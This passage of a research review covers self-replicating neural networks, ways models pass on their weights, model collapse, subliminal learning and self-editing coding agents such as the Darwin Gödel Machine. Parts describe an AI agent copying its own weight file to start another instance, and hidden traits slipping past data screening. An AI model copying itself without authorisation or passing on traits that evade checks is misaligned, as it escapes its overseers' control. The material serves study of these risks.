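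| With one mutation (generation 2) | Slightly larger network | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
| With both mutations (generation 3) | Learning rate 2.5 times as high | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

Each mutation deleted the break between two lines of arithmetic. The trainer couldn't read the merged line, so it skipped both calculations. By generation 16, copy fidelity had reached 92%, and all 88 replicators that could still reproduce carried both mutations. The error rate per byte had fallen about 35-fold, to roughly one in 33,000.

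Damage to the description had improved the machine because some of the 48 lines held the settings at bad values, and losing those lines helped. A well-tuned replicator would have had less to gain. The experiment shows that selection can use a model's own copying errors, but Hintze chose lines that tolerated errors and settings that left room for improvement.

As copying improved, the share of offspring carrying a mutation fell from about 94% to about 8%. Most of the mutations that still occurred were lethal, because most of the text was still ordinary code. Hintze describes only one population under this rule, so we don't know how often such a population would die out in the bottleneck.

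### Selection for speed alone

In an earlier run, Hintze started from the same ancestor but favored parents that used less computation to train their networks, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutation then corrupted the lines that held one replicator's settings, so it barely trained its network. Because this took almost no computation, replicators like it filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Their offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population was extinct in generation 18.

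Under the fixed budget, the same mutant could have made at most 39 offspring instead of 24. They would all have been sterile, so the line would have ended after one generation. The mutation was equally harmful under both rules, but only selection for speed let it take over.

Baugh and McMullin's populations in Tierra collapsed in a similar way, and neither world checked that a new program worked before giving it room.

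Selection for speed works well when only finished copies count. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) describes programs that each train a small network to write out the program's own code. A program starts its offspring only after the network has reproduced the code correctly, so a program whose network barely learns never reproduces, however fast it runs. The program then makes random changes to a few chosen settings, such as the learning rate. At most 16 programs could run at once, and the system killed the oldest to make room for new ones. Over 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41.

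### What single lineages kept and lost

Simulating populations for hundreds of generations took too much computing time, so Hintze followed single lineages instead. At each step a few offspring competed, and the best one replaced the parent even if the parent was better. Each of the three lineages had something extra in its text.

| Extra content | What selection rewarded | What improved | What decayed |
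|---|---|---|---|
| A short story that nothing used | Accurate, cheap copying | The cost of a copy fell more than 20,000-fold | The story lost words, its title and 40% of its length |
| 100 questions with answers | Accurate, cheap copying | Nothing | 26 of the 100 lines mutated in 300 steps |
| A strategy for a simple game | The strategy's score | The score became perfect at step 107 | Copying became dearer, and the source of new variants lost part of its range |

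In the game, blocks fall towards a catcher that can move left or right. It has to catch narrow blocks and avoid wide ones. Its sensors have a gap in the middle, so it can't tell the two apart from a single reading and must remember earlier readings to play well. The strategy is a row of 64 letters, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory. Each letter stands for one of 12 responses.

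There are about 10⁶⁹ such strategies. The lineage started with one that handled 47.5% of the test blocks correctly. Within eight steps it beat 77.5%, the best possible score without memory, and at step 107 it handled every block correctly. By then the box had scored about 2,100 offspring, and the search had taken an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. The large number of possible strategies did not make a good one hard to find, because partial successes led towards it.

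The language model added little to the search. Hintze also simulated 30 lineages in which an ordinary program mutated the 64 letters under the same kind of selection, and these improved about as fast. The experiment does show that a replicator can carry the strategy, vary it and go on copying itself.

A network that had memorised its whole text would rarely have changed the strategy, so this replicator's trainer showed the network eight versions of the text at once, with about one strategy letter in 16 replaced at random. This made the network's predictions uncertain for the strategy letters but not for the rest of the text. An offspring differed from its parent in about four of the 64 strategy letters, and 80% of offspring were identical to their parent everywhere else.

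Hintze compares this to disease-causing bacteria, which have stretches of DNA that mutate much faster than the rest. This arrangement avoids the usual conflict between accurate copying and a good supply of variants, because it concentrates mutations where they can't stop reproduction.

Mutation also damaged the device itself at step 97, after which it could no longer introduce three of the 12 letters. An earlier error, at step 2, was elsewhere in the code and often doubled the resources needed to make a copy. Neither change lowered the score, so selection didn't remove either. The lineage still reached a perfect strategy, but it had lost some of its ability to evolve, and a harder task might have exposed the loss.

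The lineage with the story changed most. The number of operations needed to make a copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion, partly because the network lost its attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate one piece of text to another. Without that layer, the model's descendants were close to a lookup table, but they could still store which byte belongs in which position, which is all that copying the text requires.

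Hintze sums up the three lineages by saying that what selection doesn't act on drifts, but this is only partly right for the story. Two deletions removed most of the lost text, and each left less to copy, so selection probably favoured them. This fits the expectation that selection for quick copying would remove the optional part, D, from von Neumann's machine. The garbled words that remained look more like chance errors.

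The lineage with the 100 questions shows a slower kind of loss. A network trained only to write out its text could copy every fact but answer none of the questions, so the trainer also taught it the answers separately. At first the lineage answered all 100 questions correctly. After 300 steps it still answered 84 correctly, although errors had altered 26 of the lines. At least ten altered lines therefore still gave the right answer, probably because most errors were in the question. At that pace, errors would alter half the lines in about 700 steps.

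The story lineage and the question lineage had the same selection rule and nearly the same adjustable settings. One became 20,000 times more efficient, while none of the other's 601 offspring was an improvement. The extra training on answers may explain part of the difference, but so may luck. With only one lineage of each kind, the two explanations can't be separated.

We also can't learn anything about extinction from these lineages, because when an offspring was sterile, the procedure tried another one to keep the line from ending by accident. Replacing the parent every time let slightly harmful changes persist that a large population would usually have removed.

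### Ancestors that somebody designed

None of these replicators arose by itself, and none could have designed another. Hintze asked other language models to write a replicator, giving them a description of the box and up to five attempts with feedback. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized models with public weights. All 18 smaller models failed. The smallest model that succeeded had 27 billion weights, more than 20,000 times as many as the largest network in the lineages above. The lineages therefore show what random copying errors can do, but not what a model could achieve by revising its own program on purpose.

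The designer's choices also affect what can evolve later. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) studied the rare randomly assembled programs in Avida that could copy themselves. These programs fell into two classes, one of which was better at evolving faster replication. The researchers traced the difference to how each class copied itself. A differently built ancestor might therefore have given Hintze quite different results, even with the same box and the same selection.

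In two of the replicators that other models wrote, the network multiplied its own scores before the box picked a byte. This made the most likely byte even more likely and copying errors rarer. A replicator could therefore partly cancel the randomness in the box's choice, although the box had fixed how random that choice would be.

### An earlier experiment with self-made errors

Before Hintze, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) had already let networks produce their own mutations. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, they followed 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network inherited 100 bits, which a separate decoder turned into the Python code for building it. The network then learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy strings of bits. Networks that recognised digits better had more offspring, and the networks' copying errors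 were the mutations.

In the first 15 generations, the average copy contained between two and seven errors, enough to wipe out a replicator that can't tolerate any. This population survived because its decoder, which the researchers had trained on noisy strings for that purpose, turned most altered strings into working code. By the last 500 generations, the average had fallen to 0.04 errors per copy, 175 times lower than at its peak. The share of lethal mutations also fell, which Shvartzman and Ram interpreted as survival of the flattest.

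One lineage survived a mutation that badly damaged its copying, which a strict view of fragility would rule out. The mutation improved digit recognition but raised the number of copying errors from less than 0.02 per copy to 5.5. Only about 6% of the mutant's offspring could survive. One survivor carried six new mutations that together restored accurate copying. Three of them reversed earlier changes, and the other three eventually spread through the whole population. An accurate copier would almost never have made this combination, which the mutant produced in one generation.

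Copying also depended on a network's input. When the networks received random images instead of digits, the mutation rate rose 2.3-fold. Unfamiliar input, a disturbance from outside, could therefore affect copying and cause inherited changes.

Hintze's main finding was that networks can evolve through their own copying errors, and that selection makes their copying more accurate. Shvartzman and Ram's independent experiment makes it unlikely that this is a quirk of one system. But both experiments relied on a tolerant way of turning inherited information into a working network. Shvartzman and Ram also tried several ancestors beforehand and kept the one with the most viable descendants after 100 generations.

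## Passing on a model's weights: exact, altered and taught copies

The models in these experiments trained a new network from scratch in every generation. Large language models cost far too much to rebuild this way, but a trained network is also a file that a parent can pass on, either with the weights copied exactly or with some of them changed. A parent without access to the file can still teach a new network to imitate the parent.

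### Exact copies of the file

An AI agent with access to a computer's file system can copy the file that holds its weights and start a second instance of itself. Hintze notes that other researchers demonstrated this in 2024. The agent doesn't need to read or understand its weights, because the operating system does the copying.

Copies of a model's weights are almost always exact, even though disks and cables introduce errors. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 112 billion bits. If one bit in a billion were copied wrongly, the average copy would contain 112 errors, and practically no copy would be exact.

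Computers solve this problem with checksums. The simplest checksum is the sum of the numbers in a file. If a file contains 12, 7 and 30, its checksum is 49, so a copy that adds up to 50 has changed. A sum misses errors that cancel out and numbers that have swapped places. Practical checksums therefore depend on the value and position of every bit, so that almost any change to the file gives a completely different number. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number, and a random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of leaving it the same.

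A computer can use checksums to find the damaged parts of a file, but it has to copy those parts again to repair them. Suppose it divides the model into 14,000 blocks of a million bytes and checks each block. At one error per billion bits, about 112 blocks arrive damaged, and the computer sends only those again. This produces an exact copy with less than 1% extra copying. The formula for copy fidelity therefore puts no practical limit on the size of a model that copies itself as a file.

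A lineage of exact copies can spread but not evolve. Selection could still act for a while in a mixed population. If ten different models were copying themselves and one did it more often than the others, it could replace them.

Checksums protect the stored file, but a computer runs a model from a second copy in its memory, where a hardware fault or an attacker can flip bits. A flipped bit there is a disturbance to the body, and it disappears when the computer reloads the file. If a program saves the damaged weights and passes them on before then, the flipped bit becomes a mutation.

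*Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which about one bit in 3,300 was flipped at random in a language model with 125 million weights, changing roughly one weight in 400. Most trials left the model's predictions close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) ruined them. The paper also identifies single bits that could cause such a failure on their own. *SANAI* (2026) tested higher error rates, up to 8%, and language models without protection collapsed at every rate. With an error-correcting code embedded in their weights, the models worked almost normally at rates of up to 6%.

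### Weights that encode their own copying program

Hintze also let the weights themselves mutate, using a network with 10,761 weights that had learned to write out one program. One generation went like this:

1. A computer prompted the network, which wrote out the program.
2. The program loaded the parent's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the offspring.
3. The offspring wrote out its own version of the program, and the cycle repeated.

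Here the weights are the description, and the program that the network writes is part of the body. Offspring inherited only the weights, so they did not inherit errors the network made while writing the program. Changed weights, however, could make them write a different program.

The program also contained a strategy for a game in which a catcher must tell narrow blocks from wide ones. The ancestor handled 40 of the 80 test blocks correctly, and each additional correct block raised a network's expected number of offspring by 20%. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 networks at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. A mutation typically changed a weight by about a quarter of the standard deviation of the weights in the same part of the network.

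| Chance that a weight changes | Average changes per copy | Mean score of working networks at the end | Best score of any population | Share of networks still working at the end | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% | Not comparable, as few populations were left | 75 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 59% | 73% | 26% | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 60% | 77% | 61% | None reported |
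| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% | 75% | None reported |

The scores rose slightly and then stalled. No population beat the best strategy without memory, which scores 77.5%, whereas the lineage that mutated only its strategy letters had reached a perfect score in 107 steps.

About 90% of the networks worked at the start. At the lowest mutation rate, around 97% of copies had exactly their parent's weights, yet the share of working networks fell to 75%. New mutations can't explain a loss that large, so most of the damage must have accumulated over earlier generations. At the highest rate, most populations accumulated enough damage to end in mutational meltdown.

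Hintze's explanation is that the same weights encoded both the strategy and the copying program. Of the 2,030 bytes a network wrote out, 1,430 were code, so a mutation that changed the text usually changed the code, and most such changes broke the replicator. The strategy may also have been hard to improve because the program stored each of the strategy's 64 entries as eight letters and read them by majority, so several letters had to change before the entry did.

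In 12 of the populations with the highest mutation rate, mutation stopped altogether. The networks had started writing "#0" in the middle of the line of code that changed the weights. Python treats everything after a "#" as a comment, so it skipped the rest of the line and copied the weights unchanged. This change arose independently in all 12 populations, and it spread because a parent that doesn't mutate its offspring has no offspring with new lethal mutations.

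Hintze then tried to prevent this by barring any network identical to its parent from reproducing. All 80 populations he ran under this rule died out, some by meltdown and others because too few networks differed from their parents.

These results support the argument from fragility for one kind of machine, a small network that has to reproduce its own copying program from memory. We can learn much less from them about a large AI agent, which can leave the copying to the operating system. The agent has to be able to give the right command, but a mutation in its weights can't damage the command itself. Whether the argument applies to such an agent then depends on how much a large model's abilities suffer when its weights change.

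### How much random change large models tolerate

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested randomly altered copies of models from the Qwen2.5 language model family. They made 500 altered copies of a model by adding a small random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. They then counted how many copies did at least as well as the original on school mathematics and on Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

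| Size of the model | Altered models that matched or beat the original at school mathematics | At Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 0% | 8% |
| 32 billion weights | 64% | 60% |

These shares understate how many altered models still work, because a copy that scores slightly lower than the original counts as a failure. Since scores vary by chance, an equally good altered model would match or beat the original's score only about half the time. A share of 60% is therefore consistent with most changes making little difference. The test did not measure whether an altered model could still copy itself.

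Gan and Isola concluded that a large pretrained model is surrounded by specialists, models with slightly different weights that are each better at one task and worse at others. They generated 5,000 altered models, tested them on 200 examples, and had the best 50 vote on each answer. This worked about as well as standard training methods. Part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On school mathematics, one model gained 19 percentage points from formatting and 12 from correctly solving problems that the original had got wrong.

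Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then achieved similar ones without changing any weights. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. To make each variant, Dufour and colleagues added a fixed random number to each token's score, so the variant favoured some tokens over others. They kept the selection and voting. This raised a 7-billion-weight model from 63.3% to 81.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while altering the weights raised it to 74.7%.

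Dufour and colleagues don't dispute that many altered models work well. But if most of them differ from the original mainly in which words they favour, a population of them gives selection fewer useful differences to act on than the word "specialist" suggests. The experiments on language models stopped at 7 billion weights, so larger models may have more useful variants.

The size of the change matters a great deal. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested models on writing code and found that noise of 0.003 or more in the weights caused a steep decline in many of them. At 0.01, the performance of LLaMA-3.1, which has 8 billion weights, fell almost to zero. Models whose weights had been rounded to save memory generally tolerated more noise than the originals.

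These thresholds suggest that a lineage could survive many single mutations and still decay. Independent random changes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of generations. If every generation added noise of 0.001 and nothing removed the worse copies, the total would reach 0.003 after nine generations and 0.01 after a hundred. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different models and tasks, but it shows why we can't use a 60% success rate after one round of mutation to predict the rate after a hundred.

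### Single weights that can ruin a model

A model is far more sensitive to changes in a few of its weights than in the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. In Llama-7B, setting the one "super weight" to zero makes the output meaningless, whereas removing thousands of other unusually large weights does not, according to *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of the work.

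*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models. The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Removing the super weights raised OLMo-7B's perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, the researchers removed weights chosen only for their large size and found no measurable effect. Those models may have super weights elsewhere, or they may have none.

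A random mutation would rarely change such a weight. If one weight in 7 billion is critical and a mutation replaces 1,000 weights at random, the chance of replacing the critical one is about one in 7 million. Adding noise to every weight always changes the critical one, but Gan and Isola's results suggest that a small change usually does little harm.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether training these weights was a good way to adapt a model. Training only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights reduced the models to random guessing on a multiple-choice science test. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of a smaller model, its accuracy rose from about 61% to 64%. The weights that most need to stay intact therefore seem to be poor sources of useful variation, while there is plenty of room for change elsewhere in the network. This is close to von Neumann's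 division between the copying machinery and the optional part, D.

### Algorithms that breed language models

Engineers already improve large models by mutation and selection. In an *evolution strategy*, an ordinary program makes randomly altered copies of a model, scores each copy on a task, and moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that did well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues adjusted every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights this way (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025). They needed only 30 altered copies per round, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

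On Countdown, the method raised a 3-billion-weight model's score from 10% to 60.5%. The best result from reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on scored answers, was 32.5%. Random changes to billions of weights at once can clearly be useful, though the argument from fragility would lead us to expect them to be nearly useless.

However, an outside program does all the copying, mutating and selecting. It also blends the 30 copies into a single successor and then deletes them, so no altered copy has offspring of its own.

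Researchers disagree about whether training a model with evolution strategies harms its other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way got steadily worse at an earlier skill. Their weights also moved about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the weights moved 41 to 44 times as far as under GRPO, and that the models forgot little. One of their models, trained on mathematics, improved its average score on four tests of other subjects from 42.9% to 44.0%.

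Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since it came from a single model with a small training set and one test of an old skill. Their own evidence is broader, but their training runs lasted only one or two passes through the data. They accept that repeated training on new tasks might preserve old abilities less reliably, and a lineage would go through many rounds of such training.

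Ba and colleagues also found that undoing the smallest weight changes, which made up 78% to 93% of all changes depending on the model, left performance on the trained task roughly the same. They describe these small changes as a random walk in directions that hardly affect the score. In a population that reproduced, harmless changes of this kind could spread by genetic drift.

Some algorithms also give a model two parents. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, started with ten versions of a 2-billion-weight model, each fine-tuned for a different subject. The versions differed only in their LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model while its original weights stay fixed. The algorithm went through these steps:

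1. It picked pairs of parents, favouring those with higher scores.
2. It averaged their adapters, giving more weight to the better parent.
3. It added random noise to some of the numbers.
4. It kept the best models, filled the remaining places by a lottery that favoured high scores, and started again.

An extended version of the algorithm improved accuracy by up to 54.8% over the best starting model, using only 200 examples per task. The noise affected only the adapters, so it could not damage the original model underneath.

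Averaging can also reduce random damage. If two copies of one ancestor have each picked up independent noise, the noise in their average is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 29%. Averaging 100 such copies would remove 90% of it. A lineage with one parent per generation can't counter Muller's ratchet this way, so averaging might let a population of models tolerate more copying error.

So far, merging has depended on the models being closely related. The parent models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment all came from the same original model, and *EvoMerge* (2024), an early proposal for breeding language models, leaves crosses between models with different origins to future research. *EvoMerge* also suggests exempting the best few models from mutation, so that a bad round can't make every candidate worse. A population without a breeder to choose those models would lack this safeguard.

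### Teaching a successor

A model can also pass on what it has learned by writing text for a new network to learn from. Developers already use this method. Hintze notes that the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, learned partly from larger models in its family. He tested whether the version without chat training could reproduce by teaching.

Qwen3-0.6B has about 600 million weights, and Alibaba trained it on some 36 trillion tokens. An inherited program can't contain that much text, and the model doesn't remember most of it word for word. Hintze therefore used a 14,258-byte program that gets its training material from the parent model. The program has the parent write many texts with no topic given, builds an untrained network of the same design, and then trains that network to match the probabilities that the parent assigns to every possible next token. At regular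 intervals, it also trains the network on the program itself.

The parent was too small to write such a program, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to reproduce one. He then trained a series of children on between 25 million and 2 billion tokens of the parent's text. The table compares the parent with the child trained on the most text.

| Test | Parent | Child after 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Margin over chance on seven benchmarks | 100% (by definition) | 36% |
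| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming tasks solved | 81% | 39% |
| Medium programming tasks solved | 64% | 14% |
| Hard programming tasks solved | 34% | 0% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 14.5 | 29 |

The child copied the inherited program far better than it learned anything else. Of the 16 copies it wrote, 11 were exact and two of the others still worked. That is about one error in 38,000 bytes, compared with one in 5,000 for the simplest of Hintze's small replicators, though 16 copies are too few for a precise figure.

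The difference probably arises because the child was trained on the program repeatedly, but its training data included a given fact only if the parent happened to write about it. The child learned half of the facts its parent had been most confident of and a quarter of the others. A lineage of taught copies could therefore keep its ability to reproduce while losing most of what made it useful.

Hintze ran one more generation from a child trained on 800 million tokens. The child wrote a working program, which trained a grandchild on only 100 million tokens, the amount set in the inherited program. The grandchild had no viable offspring, and neither did a child trained on that amount. Hintze has therefore not yet shown that a lineage of taught models can sustain itself.

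Producing and training the best child took about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre chip, and cost $100 to $200. On an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, it took about three days. Hintze estimates that training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days and give it about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge. Training a population of 100 such children on one RTX 5090 would take about four and a half years.

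These costs are high for an amateur but tiny for a large AI company. Alibaba had used 18,000 times as many tokens as the best child learned from, so the child's poor results are partly due to how little training it received. Hintze's best-fitting curve suggests that children would level off at about 41% of the parent's margin over chance, but a straight line fits equally well. We therefore can't predict from these results how good a child could become with much more training.

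Teaching a successor has little advantage for a replicator that can access its own weight file, because copying the file takes few resources and loses no information. Teaching would matter mainly for a model that can't access its weights or whose successor has a different design.

### What a chain of students loses

If each model learns only from the previous one, the losses add up. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained on one another's output first lose rarer kinds of content and eventually produce text that barely resembles the original data. This is called *model collapse*.

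Part of the loss comes from chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million texts that a model writes, and its successor learns from a million of these texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is about 37%. In that case, the successor doesn't learn the fact and can't pass it on. If the fact appears three times, the successor may mention it three times as often as its parent did. This is genetic drift acting on the content of texts, and a larger sample slows it just as a larger population slows drift in organisms.

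Variety shrinks for the same reason. Suppose a very simple model measures the average and spread of 100 numbers, then draws 100 new numbers from a distribution with that average and spread for the next model to learn from. On average, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls by 1% each generation, because a sample rarely includes the full range of what produced it. After 69 generations, the expected variance is half its original value.

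Hintze cites a 2024 finding by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models don't collapse if real data keeps being added to the training set. Suppose a tenth of every generation's training text comes from the original source, which serves as a fixed reference copy. A fact that has vanished then reappears at a tenth of its original frequency, and on average the gap between its current and original frequency halves about every seven generations.

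Hintze's taught lineage had no such source, so he expects every further generation to lose more. An AI system that could collect human writing for its successors would not face the same limit.

Errors in teaching are also systematic. Hintze cites studies in which chains of learners tend to converge on whatever is easiest to learn, and evidence that language models amplify their own biases. Taught lineages could therefore drift in behaviour without any selection. If their networks had the same design, lineages with different ancestors might even drift towards similar behaviour.

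### Traits hidden in training data

A student model can also pick up traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although the numbers had no apparent connection to cats. They called this *subliminal learning*.

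The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same original model, but not when they came from different ones. A likely reason is that related models respond to training in similar ways, so adjusting a student's weights to imitate its teacher on one task also moves it closer to the teacher on others.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Another team later found it in one of Google's Gemma models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. If this is right, the transfer of hidden traits depends on the student's training method as well as its training data, and other methods might avoid the problem. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can test this explanation properly only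 on open models.

A developer could try to stop a lineage from passing on an unwanted trait by searching the training data for signs of it, but subliminal learning weakens this safeguard because numbers like these would pass the search. A checksum wouldn't help either, because it could confirm that the student received the teacher's text intact but couldn't show which habits the student would learn from it.

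Hintze's taught models are less likely to inherit hidden traits because each child starts from random weights instead of a copy of its parent's. But the child learns to match all of the parent's probabilities, including small preferences that rarely show up in the parent's text, so it might inherit some hidden traits anyway.

### Copying the weights and then fine-tuning

Hintze suggests a way to combine the strengths of copying and teaching. A model would copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on a collection of texts, which the offspring would also inherit. Mutations would occur in the texts. The offspring would keep nearly everything its parent had learned, and producing it would require one fine-tuning run.

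Hintze did not test this and knows of no one who has, though some of the parts exist. Researchers have built language models that write their own fine-tuning data and learn from it, and others have bred populations of models by merging and mutation. But as far as he knows, none of these systems passes on a collection of texts that mutates and undergoes selection.

A lineage of this kind would avoid several of the problems that stopped the others. Ordinary software would copy the weights, so mutations could not damage the copying program. A misspelt or missing sentence in a large collection of texts would rarely ruin the model trained on it, so most mutations would probably be viable. A model could also change the texts deliberately, by writing down what it had learned for its offspring to study. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who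 believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

Such a lineage could still decay. If every generation fine-tuned the weights that its parent had already fine-tuned, losses of older skills could build up, as they did in some of the experiments with evolution strategies. Each generation could avoid this by starting from a stored copy of the original weights and inheriting only the texts, but it would then have to relearn all of its ancestors' changes. Selection might also favour lineages that stopped changing their texts, as it favoured the networks that stopped mutating their weights. Whether it did would depend on how often changes to the texts made the offspring worse, which nobody has measured.

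## Agents that revise their own code, instructions and memory

Copying errors change a description at random, but an AI agent that edits its successor's files can read them first, decide what to change, run the result and repair what it broke. Von Neumann imagined machines that would write some of their experience into their offspring's descriptions, and coding agents can now do this. The software around the model is ordinary code, short enough for the model to read and change, though agents can't make sense of their own weights.

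### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and an archive that contains only that agent. It then repeats these steps:

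1. It picks a parent from the archive by a lottery that favours high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system checks that the offspring runs and can still edit code. If not, it discards the offspring.
5. The offspring attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It then joins the archive, even if its score is low.

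An agent's weight in the lottery is 1/(1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5))) divided by one plus its number of working offspring, where *a* is the share of tasks it solves. If neither has working offspring, an agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth. Their chances are about equal once the better agent has nine working offspring and the weaker one still has none. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of reproducing, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

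The language model never changes. Offspring inherit the code and prompts around it, and the improvements were better tools and working methods. One edit let the agent replace a short piece of text in a file, whereas earlier versions had to overwrite the whole file. Another had the agent attempt a task several times and choose the best solution.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed.

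| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on 50 Polyglot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot gain shrank on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two further results suggest that the agents hadn't just adapted to their test tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the initial agent's score, although it had evolved without any Polyglot tasks. Its code also worked with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks with the evolved code and 19.0% with the original.

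### Deliberate edits compared with random ones

On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the offspring could still edit code, so nearly half of the deliberate changes were lethal. Given the size of those changes, this is more than a modest improvement on random editing.

| | Copying errors in Hintze's simplest replicator | Schulte and colleagues' random edits | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change | A wrong byte | One piece of code copied, deleted or swapped | A new feature, sometimes over 100 lines |
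| Test of a working copy | It can reproduce | It passes the program's tests | It runs and can still edit code |
| Share that worked | 0 of 17 | 36.8% | 51.3% |
| Direction | None | None | Towards better coding |

The tests differ in strictness, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But random edits become much more harmful as they accumulate. In Petke and colleagues' experiments on Java programs, few sequences of even five edits passed the tests. Adding a hundred random lines would almost certainly break a program, whereas a coding agent that adds a hundred lines has about an even chance of producing a working successor.

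That chance depends on which agent does the editing. When the initial agent made every edit, only 32.5% of offspring could still edit code. The gap was wider on Polyglot, where 75% of self-edited offspring worked, compared with 23% of those edited by the initial agent (He, 2026, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*). Hintze's replicators evolved to copy themselves more accurately, and these agent lineages seem to have become better at changing themselves without breaking.

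His main concern was whether the edits were aimed at anything more specific than working code. The system picks a failed task at random from those the parent failed. If an edit responds to that failure, the offspring should solve that task more often than it solves the others the parent failed. He took the idea from Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück's experiment, which tested whether mutations in bacteria arise in response to the conditions that select them.

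In 145 edits from the system's public logs, the offspring solved the chosen task 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen task and 11.6% for the others, a difference that could be luck. An advantage of eight percentage points would have shown up about 89% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. The instructions partly explain the result, because they required improvements that weren't specific to the failed task. Early in one run, three different failures all led to the same proposal, to let the editing tool change a range of lines.

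The edits did not reliably improve performance either. A typical edit in the SWE-bench run fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Offspring inherited most of the difference between two parents' scores, so selecting higher-scoring parents could raise scores over time. In a simulation of the run where the edits' true effect averaged zero, the best score after selection had a median of 51%, close to the 50% that the real system reached. The simulation used figures measured in the same runs, so it shows only that selection alone could have produced the rise.

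This weakens the claim that AI self-revision is strongly directed, at least for the 2024 models in this experiment. The language model made large changes that often worked, but selection among them may have produced most of the progress, as it does in organisms. The version without an archive supports this reading, because it kept every working offspring whatever its score and barely improved in 80 rounds.

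Better evidence may give the edits more direction. In the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the editing agent compares its attempts at two tasks, or compares its attempt at one task with another lineage's. If an agent fails two tasks in the same way, the fault is more likely to lie in its code than in either task. After only 24 edits, the best agent's score on a set of Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. An otherwise similar system that showed the editor one failure at a time reached 77.9%. Removing either kind of comparison lowered the score by 13 to 19 points. Liu and colleagues ran few repeats, so the exact margins are uncertain.

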